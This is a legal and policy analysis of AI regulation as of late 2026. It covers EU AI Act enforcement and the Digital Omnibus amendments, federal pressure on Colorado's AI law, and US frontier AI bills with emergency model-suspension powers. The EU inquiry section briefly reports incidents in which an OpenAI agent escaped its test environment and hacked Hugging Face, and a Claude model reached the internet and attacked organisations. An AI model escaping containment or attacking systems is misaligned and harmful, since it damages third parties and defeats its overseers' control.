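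### Who supervises models and the systems built on them

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, the finished product that people use. Since August 2025, model developers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

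Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce these rules themselves. They do enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including the requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants.

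The two areas overlap when one company supplies both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Article 75 of the *EU AI Act*, as passed in 2024, let the AI Office supervise such a system but did not state that this power was exclusive. The European Union (2024) explained in the preamble that supervision at EU level would avoid overlapping responsibilities. Amendments in July 2026 made the power exclusive, subject to exceptions, and extended it to systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group.

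| What a company supplies | Who enforces the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot built on the company's own model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool built on another company's model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| AI within a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor |
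| AI that is part of a medical device | National authority |

The exceptions also leave national authorities in charge of AI in critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts, even if the same company built both the AI system and its underlying model. National authorities still supervise employers that use another company's chatbot.

If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's control breaks the Act, it can send the Office a request with its reasons. The Office must reply within four months but may decline to act. National authorities cannot vote to overrule it, unlike the data protection regulators that objected to Ireland's decisions. This prevents a member state from attracting AI companies with lenient supervision, and it lets one office build expertise that 27 authorities might lack. But if the AI Office is short of staff or yields to political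 pressure, no other authority can enforce the model rules in its place.

### AI in products that sector law already covers

Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to check the product.

Section A includes toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply directly to AI in these products alongside the sector law. A manufacturer can have its product checked against both laws in one assessment.

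Section B includes cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. Hardly any of the Act's requirements apply directly to AI in these products. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's own law. A medical device maker knows when it must comply with the Act, but equivalent protection for cars depends on when the Commission updates the vehicle rules and how closely those rules follow the Act.

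### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, after companies and member states complained about the pace of the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Many governments had also been slow to set up authorities. Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

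| Change in the adopted text | Effect on protection |
|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026 | Lowers it for 16 months, and longer for some systems |
| Rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027 | Lowers it for 12 months, and longer for some systems |
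| Generative AI already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to mark its output as artificial | Lowered it for four months |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Raises it |
| Machinery moves from Section A to Section B | Moves it, if the Commission writes equivalent rules in time |
| The Commission must identify AI Act duties that Section A laws duplicate, and limit them | Moves it, if the duties really are equivalent |
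| Narrower wording for "safety component" | Lowers it slightly |
| Companies must support AI training for staff but need not guarantee any level of knowledge | Lowers it slightly |
| The AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a company's own model | Moves it; the effect depends on the Office |

Part of the loss from the later deadlines could be permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company that first supplies a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling that version after the rules start. The sixteen-month delay gives companies time to bring more systems under this exemption, though software that changes often may soon lose it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they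 were exempt until then. The 2024 Act already contained that date, although Cooley lists it as an extension.

A member state probably can't fill the gap with its own law. Article 114 restricts governments once the EU has adopted a common rule, even before companies have to obey it. The GDPR and discrimination law still protect job applicants rejected by a program, but neither requires all the testing and record-keeping that the AI Act will. The best argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant, and could have spent heavily on measures that later standards made useless.

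The new ban applies from December 2, 2026 and covers apps designed to undress people in photographs. It also prohibits supplying a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such images. It therefore raises the minimum safety standard for general-purpose tools in all 27 EU countries, including tools already on sale.

The machinery amendment came at short notice and was long disputed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards. Machine makers had faced overlapping requirements from the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028, and must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. This obligation is stronger than the one in aviation, where the Commission only has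 to take the Act's requirements into account. But if the Commission misses the deadline, general machinery rules will apply to AI systems in machinery without the AI Act's specific requirements.

The Commission also judges when to remove duplicated duties. It may limit a duty only where sector law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt these decisions by August 2, 2027, and either Parliament or the Council of national governments can block them.

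The new definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only provides convenience, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety. A system still counts as one if its failure would endanger people. A lift feature that saves electricity would fall outside the high-risk rules only if a malfunction couldn't hurt anyone. Most dangerous cases should remain covered, although companies now have more room to argue about borderline ones.

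Parliament and the member states also rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems that operate in a high-risk area but that the companies judge to be low-risk. The adopted text keeps the requirement and simplifies the form. It also allows companies to use sensitive personal data to detect bias only where strictly necessary, a stricter test than the Commission had proposed.

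Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the wider package that included the Omnibus because they saw it as deregulation presented as simplification. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amended Act as keeping its basic approach of stricter rules for riskier systems. The adopted text supports that description, but it also gives many people less protection until at least December 2027 than the 2024 Act would have given them.

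### The first inquiries into model developers

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Two weeks earlier, it had adopted its procedure for such cases in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

The AI Office's first inquiries concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. The Office considered the documents they had already volunteered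 insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

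The main legal obstacle is Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

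The Act's text supports arguments both for and against covering unreleased models. Developers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, which suggests that the EU meant to cover some of what happens in the laboratory. But if Article 2 excludes unreleased models from the Act, the duty to assess their risks may not apply before release. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

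The Commission would have a stronger case over a model already on sale in the EU. If the company released the model later, the Commission could ask whether the company's risk assessment accounted for the incident.

If the exemption does apply, national authorities can't use the AI Act against the companies either. Prosecutors could still investigate the hacking, and data protection regulators could act if the agents obtained personal data. A member state might also try to write its own safety rules for laboratory testing, arguing that the EU has left the subject unregulated. No court has decided whether it could, and the companies could point to the Act's preamble, which lists development among the activities that governments may not restrict.

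## Federal pressure on Colorado's AI law without a pre-empting statute

The United States has no statute comparable to the EU's AI Act. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order intended to curb state AI laws. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, but he used it to tell federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing federal powers to use against their laws. Five months later, Colorado replaced the country's first comprehensive state AI law with a weaker one, before any court had decided whether the original was lawful.

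### What the order told agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, Federal Register, 2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state standards. It criticizes only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", on the grounds that the ban might force AI models to produce false results.

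| Who | Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Done on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | No notice by June |
| FTC | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposal in July |
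| FCC | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | Still waiting for the list in June |
| White House advisers | Recommend a pre-emption law to Congress | None | Four-page outline in March |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) called the assignments tough because agencies had to invent policies that would survive in court.

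Much of the plan depended on Commerce's list. Commerce needed it to decide which states would lose money, and the FCC's 90 days would start only once Commerce published it. The list could not cancel a law, because that would take a lawsuit and a court order, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The money was to come from a $42 billion broadband programme, which had roughly $21 billion left after its first round of proposals, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). The order applies only to funds for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. In September, Commerce invited states to propose more construction and postponed its guidance on other uses. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators were still pressing for that guidance on September 30. Until Commerce issues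 the guidance, a state can't work out how much funding it might lose because of its AI law.

Trump also told every agency to consider attaching conditions to its other discretionary grants. A state whose AI law conflicts with the order could be asked to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the law while receiving the money. Such an agreement would suspend the law without a court ruling or a vote in Congress.

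The FTC's proposal relies on conflict pre-emption. The FTC (2026) reasons that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological ends. A state law that requires such distortion would therefore conflict with the federal ban on deception. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says the proposal is aimed at *undisclosed* objectives, so a company might be able to obey both laws by telling customers what it had changed. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar declaration by the FDA. The FTC's example was Colorado's 2024 law, which the state had already replaced.

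The order's recommendation to Congress exempts state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions apply only to that recommendation, so the Justice Department's task force may still challenge a state AI law on any subject.

### What Colorado required in 2024

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. The law required developers of these systems, and the "deployers" that used them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, whether intended or not. Employers would have needed risk-management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

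Suppose a program that ranks job applicants marks people down for long career gaps and so rejects more women than men, although nobody designed it to consider sex. Under the 2024 law, the employer would have had to look for that pattern and deal with it. Removing the penalty makes the ranking more accurate if career gaps don't predict how well people do the job, but could make it less accurate if they do. The order's complaint about false results is about the second kind of case, so whether it is fair depends on the program.

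### From lawsuit to repeal in five weeks

The legislature had originally set a start date of February 2026, then moved it to June 30, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes. Events moved quickly as the second date approached:

- April 9, 2026: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver.
- April 24: the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).
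- April 27: the court halted enforcement of the law.
- May 1: Colorado legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189.
- May 14: Polis signed it.

xAI argued, among other things, that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The Justice Department (2026) relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits how a state may treat people differently by race or sex. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in results between groups, which it said amounted to requiring discrimination. It also objected that the law exempted programs designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado could have met the second objection by deleting the exemption. The first was an attack on the law's central duty.

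In *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, Scace (2026) describes the April 27 order as a temporary restraining order that blocks enforcement during the lawsuit. The two sides seem to have negotiated at least part of the arrangement, since the law firm Jenner & Block says xAI agreed to file a motion after the federal government stepped in. The order did not settle whether the law was constitutional.

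### The old and new duties

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the replacement.

| | 2024 law (SB 24-205) | 2026 law (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or public services |
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty |
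| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Not required |
| Developer's information for deployers | Required | Required, including known limitations and instructions for human review |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a human where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review on request |
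| Start date | February 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Colorado's new law keeps similar rights for people after a decision but drops most of the work that companies would have had to do beforehand to find and prevent discrimination. A rejected applicant can learn what part the program played and ask a person to review the decision. But one applicant can't tell whether the program rejects women more often across thousands of cases, and the new law doesn't require anyone to check.

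PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) is more accurate, since the state removed the duty that dealt most directly with a harmful result. Still, discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and the 2026 act explains how courts should divide the blame between developers and deployers. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the act also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of AI tools, so a software supplier can't shift that cost to its customers.

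Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

The 2024 law never took effect, so Coloradans lost protection they had been promised but never had. They must also wait at least six months longer for the weaker replacement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that xAI's pending case could delay the new start date. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. xAI would probably need new arguments to stop the replacement, though, because the duty it objected to most is gone.

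Colorado's officials are proceeding as if the law will start on time. Their October draft of the detailed rules keeps the January 1 start date, and Weiser's department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

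### How much the federal pressure explains

Legislators introduced the replacement one week after the Justice Department intervened. They had already tried and failed to amend the 2024 law, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The lawsuit may have added the pressure that earlier attempts lacked, but the legislative session was also about to end, and companies would have had to comply with the 2024 law from June 30.

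Colorado legislators and officials had doubts about the law long before Trump's order. Legislators had been working on a revision since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They postponed the start date in August 2025, more than three months before the order. CFO Dive reported that Polis and other state officials had wanted to revisit the law because it might affect innovation and competition. Weiser, who had to defend it in court, was also sceptical of it. Technology companies had complained about the cost, and many in the industry warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The replacement passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, which suggests few legislators wanted to keep the original.

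The changes offer some evidence about what caused them. The new law does not mention algorithmic discrimination, the idea that both xAI and the Justice Department had attacked, which fits the explanation that Colorado gave way to the lawsuit. But it also drops yearly impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and the industry's complaints about cost explain that at least as well as the lawsuit does.

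Federal pressure probably affected when Colorado acted, and it may have made legislators more willing to drop the discrimination duty completely. Even without that pressure, the 2024 law probably would not have survived intact. A threat of override works best on officials who already have doubts, whereas the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went ahead with its 2017 arbitration rule despite a possible veto.

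The episode is also poor evidence about what would happen to state rules on the safety of AI models. The Justice Department did not claim that Colorado's law conflicted with a federal safety standard. If it had won on equal protection grounds, no federal AI requirement would have replaced the law, though federal discrimination law would still have applied. The same argument would hardly work against a state law that requires developers to publish safety plans or report accidents, because such a law doesn't concern how different groups are treated. The Institute for Law & AI expected the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations, but the department's announcement of the Colorado intervention relied on neither argument.

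### Different results in other states

xAI has also challenged a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. California had not spent two years trying to rewrite this law, so a lawsuit alone did not produce the retreat seen in Colorado.

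In states led by Republicans, the White House has often acted before a bill becomes law. Axios reported that it was contacting state legislators about AI bills it disliked, one at a time. In February 2026 it opposed a Utah bill, sponsored by a Republican, that would have made large AI developers publish plans for safety and child protection. The legislature ended its session the next month without passing the bill, though many bills fail for other reasons. The Utah bill came closer than Colorado's law to regulating general-purpose AI models. It also covered child protection, one of the subjects that the order had told advisers to leave to the states in their recommendation to Congress.

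In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the EU had added a ban on similar tools to its AI Act.

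Many states have kept passing AI laws despite the order, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. Connecticut has required employers since October to disclose whether AI played a part in large layoffs. But by mid-2026 only 29 states had enacted AI legislation that year, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. Tech Policy Press (2026) suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states legislating, even if it did not greatly reduce the number of laws. Some of the drop occurred because the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

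## Bills in Congress to replace state laws on frontier AI

Executive Order 14365 left it to Congress to displace state AI laws. Congress had already tried and failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The leading proposals as of December 2026 would instead impose federal safety duties on the companies that train the most capable models and leave stricter state laws in force.

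### The moratorium of 2025

The House had passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Senate Republicans wanted to pass the budget bill with 50 votes instead of the usual 60, which required every provision to directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states that regulated AI would lose access to federal broadband grants.

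Cruz kept weakening the proposal to win votes. Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) describes a final compromise that cut the ban to five years and let states legislate on children's safety online and the use of artists' likenesses. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose support he needed, then rejected it as "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", CFO Dive reported. The Senate voted to remove the moratorium the next day, but the tally overstates the opposition because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. He said afterwards that he was not giving up, according to Roll Call.

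The Institute for Law & AI points out that the moratorium would have replaced state laws aimed at AI with "essentially nothing". General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied.

### Three versions of one proposal

In June 2026 two members of the House released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more oversight of AI companies. Their draft offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used the models.

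The draft's bar on state laws reached well beyond catastrophic risks. It would displace California's law on training-data summaries and part of another on watermarks, according to a document from Trahan's office cited in a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft could also have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill, with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers, would be "an excellent first step".

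Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party. The new bill left out the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It also limited pre-emption to outside audits, incident reports and what developers disclose about catastrophic risks. California's training-data law would probably have survived, since the summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophes.

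The June draft's bar on state laws would have expired after three years, but the July bill's bar had no end date. The July bill also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections for employees.

In November, within six months of the first draft, Trahan published revisions that would let states keep stricter laws. The first draft would have overridden those laws.

### Who the July bill covers

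The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals with catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

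The duties increase with the size of the company:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
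- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over three years. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

California applies its heavier duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that spends $2 billion on training but sells little would therefore be exempt from California's framework duty, though it would fall under the federal one if its revenue passed $50 million. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would have no framework duty, because California would lose its power to impose one and the federal duty would not apply.

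### Federal and state duties compared

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it to resemble California's law. The table compares both with the federal bill as introduced in July.

| Duty | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one that meets federal minimum requirements | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Stronger |
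| Outside audit | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier for very large developers | None | None | Stronger |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat | Within 72 hours | Stronger than California's; equal to New York's deadline |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection for staff who report catastrophic dangers | No protection in the act | Weaker than California's |
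| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Stronger for any violation that lasts |
| Emergency powers | Commerce Department can suspend a model | None | None | Stronger |

Illinois passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, weeks before the June draft of the federal bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the three state statutes as closely related and lists all of them as laws the federal bill would pre-empt. Illinois would no longer be able to enforce its rules for developers on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, even where those rules were stricter than the federal bill.

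California requires a company to explain in a safety framework how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but largely lets the company decide what is sufficient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the subjects a framework must cover, including cybersecurity for unreleased models and internal governance. The federal bill has a similar list, but a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements and review them every year.

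The requirements would determine how much stronger that makes the federal duty. The Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write them, far less than federal rules usually take, and OIRA could press for cheaper ones. If the rules came late, companies would still have to publish frameworks, but the federal government would have no more control over their content than California has now.

The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework itself reduces catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks.

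This resembles the cost-benefit test that OIRA applies to rules. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths, which is an expected loss of 10 lives, but would speed up medical research enough to save 500. The verifier could find that risk acceptable. A state that thought nobody should take a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster could not order an audit against a stricter standard.

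The federal bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's law does and sets a shorter deadline for reporting it. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so it would seem to cover an escape like that of OpenAI's agent in the summer of 2026, which injured nobody.

**False statements.** California forbids frontier developers to mislead people in any statement about catastrophic risks from their models. The federal ban is weaker because it covers only the report that accompanies a new model, and only statements the company knows to be false. Fraud and consumer protection laws would still apply.

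A company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the federal bill and up to $1 million in California. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law once they had signed up to receive reports, but a suit by the US attorney general would suspend a state's suit over the same violations. State enforcement would therefore help most when the federal government doesn't act, and much less when it sues but pursues the case weakly.

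**Whistleblowers.** Members of the public could report incidents to Commerce in confidence, and employees could presumably do the same. The channel covers only incidents, not other violations such as a company ignoring its own framework, and the bill would not stop employers from firing people who report. Section 9, the pre-emption clause, would probably leave California's whistleblower protections in place, because they concern how a company treats its staff rather than what it must disclose. The bill would not extend such protections to staff in other states.

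### What states could no longer add

When it took effect, the FRONTIER Act would have matched or exceeded the California and New York laws on most duties. The main loss would have come later, because states could not have added stricter requirements, such as monthly audits, 12-hour incident reports or the publication of test results that the Act let companies keep secret. The Act also had no equivalent of the waiver California can apply for to set stricter vehicle emission rules.

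States could still have applied general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulated businesses that use AI systems, protected children and set conditions for their own purchases. Unlike FDA approval of a high-risk medical device, compliance with the bill would not have protected a developer from an injured person's lawsuit. The licensed verifiers would have been immune, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

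The wording leaves several problems:

- Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Federal frameworks and audits would not be due for a year. For up to 12 months, California would be unable to enforce its framework duty and the federal government would have nothing to enforce in its place.
- The bar covers "new substantive obligations". If "new" meant laws passed after the federal one, SB 53 would survive. Trahan's office clearly meant the bar to reach existing laws, but a court might rely on the text.
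- The federal duty to report incidents applies only to developers of frontier models, while the bar on state reporting rules refers to incidents involving any "AI model". A state might therefore be unable to require reports about a smaller model that federal law ignores.
- Section 9 does not mention state bans on releasing a dangerous model. A court could still find that such a ban obstructs the federal emergency procedure, as in *Geier*.

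### One department's power to stop a model

Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce a power that no federal agency currently has in this form. If a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or use inside the company. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgement. The company must first have a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
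2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The burden of justifying the order falls on the Secretary.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order based on written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but only with fresh findings each time.

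A federal court in Washington, D.C. could overturn a final order, but no court could suspend a provisional one except on constitutional grounds. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its outputs. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

The same section would make this procedure "the exclusive means" for any federal body, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If another agency issued an order outside this procedure, the order would be unenforceable and the company could sue. The statute itself would therefore override other authorities at the same level of government, without Commerce having to cancel their decisions.

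If a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the Department of Energy could not restrict it for that reason, even though the department employs the government's nuclear weapons scientists. It would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but need not consult anyone at Energy, Defense or Homeland Security. If the Secretary refused, no other federal official could restrict the model on that ground. A verifier that discovers an imminent danger must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act.

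The president could still direct or dismiss the Secretary, so the White House would keep much of its influence. But it would lose its choice of legal tools. For instance, it could not use the Defense Production Act to stop a model it considered an imminent catastrophic danger.

Other agencies could still use their powers for reasons other than imminent catastrophic risk. The FDA, for example, could still remove an unreliable diagnostic program from the market. Cases with mixed reasons would be harder, because section 8 applies if imminent catastrophic risk is even a "substantial part" of the justification. Oddly, an agency with power over a serious danger could act while the danger was remote but would have to stop relying on that power once it became imminent.

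A rival bill would give the emergency role to Homeland Security. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes how the department could order companies to slow down or shut off a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills, the department's orders on imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable unless the rival bill expressly referred to section 8.

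The argument for exclusivity is that a power to halt a company's main product invites abuse. Under section 8, the company knows who can issue an order, what the order must contain and when it expires. An administration that disliked a developer could not choose the agency with the fewest procedural safeguards. Congress could have kept those protections while letting a second department request an order and setting a deadline for Commerce to answer.

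### The case for the July bill

Supporters saw the bill as a trade in which states gave up a narrow set of powers and the whole country got stronger rules. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the pre-emption as matched to the functions the federal law would perform. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after its sponsors narrowed it, according to Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had also worried about the June draft. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, she called the new version the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its audits, though she still wanted changes.

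The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, emphasised that every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to meet basic transparency requirements, and that the Commerce Department could intervene in an emergency. State officials would struggle to do the same, because they have little access to classified intelligence about weapons and a state's order to stop a model would probably end up in court while the danger continued.

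National reach is a weaker argument for a federal statute than it first appears, because a developer that publishes a safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 publishes it for everyone. But California's legislature could repeal SB 53, or a court could strike it down, and people in other states would then lose a protection that their own laws don't provide. A federal statute would also give them an enforcer that answers to their own representatives.

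### The case against it

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* sets out two objections to the bill: it would pre-empt state safeguards, and it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second is especially serious for frontier AI because often only employees know that a company skipped a test or ignored a result. Auditors can find some of these failures, but they visit at intervals and see the records the company keeps.

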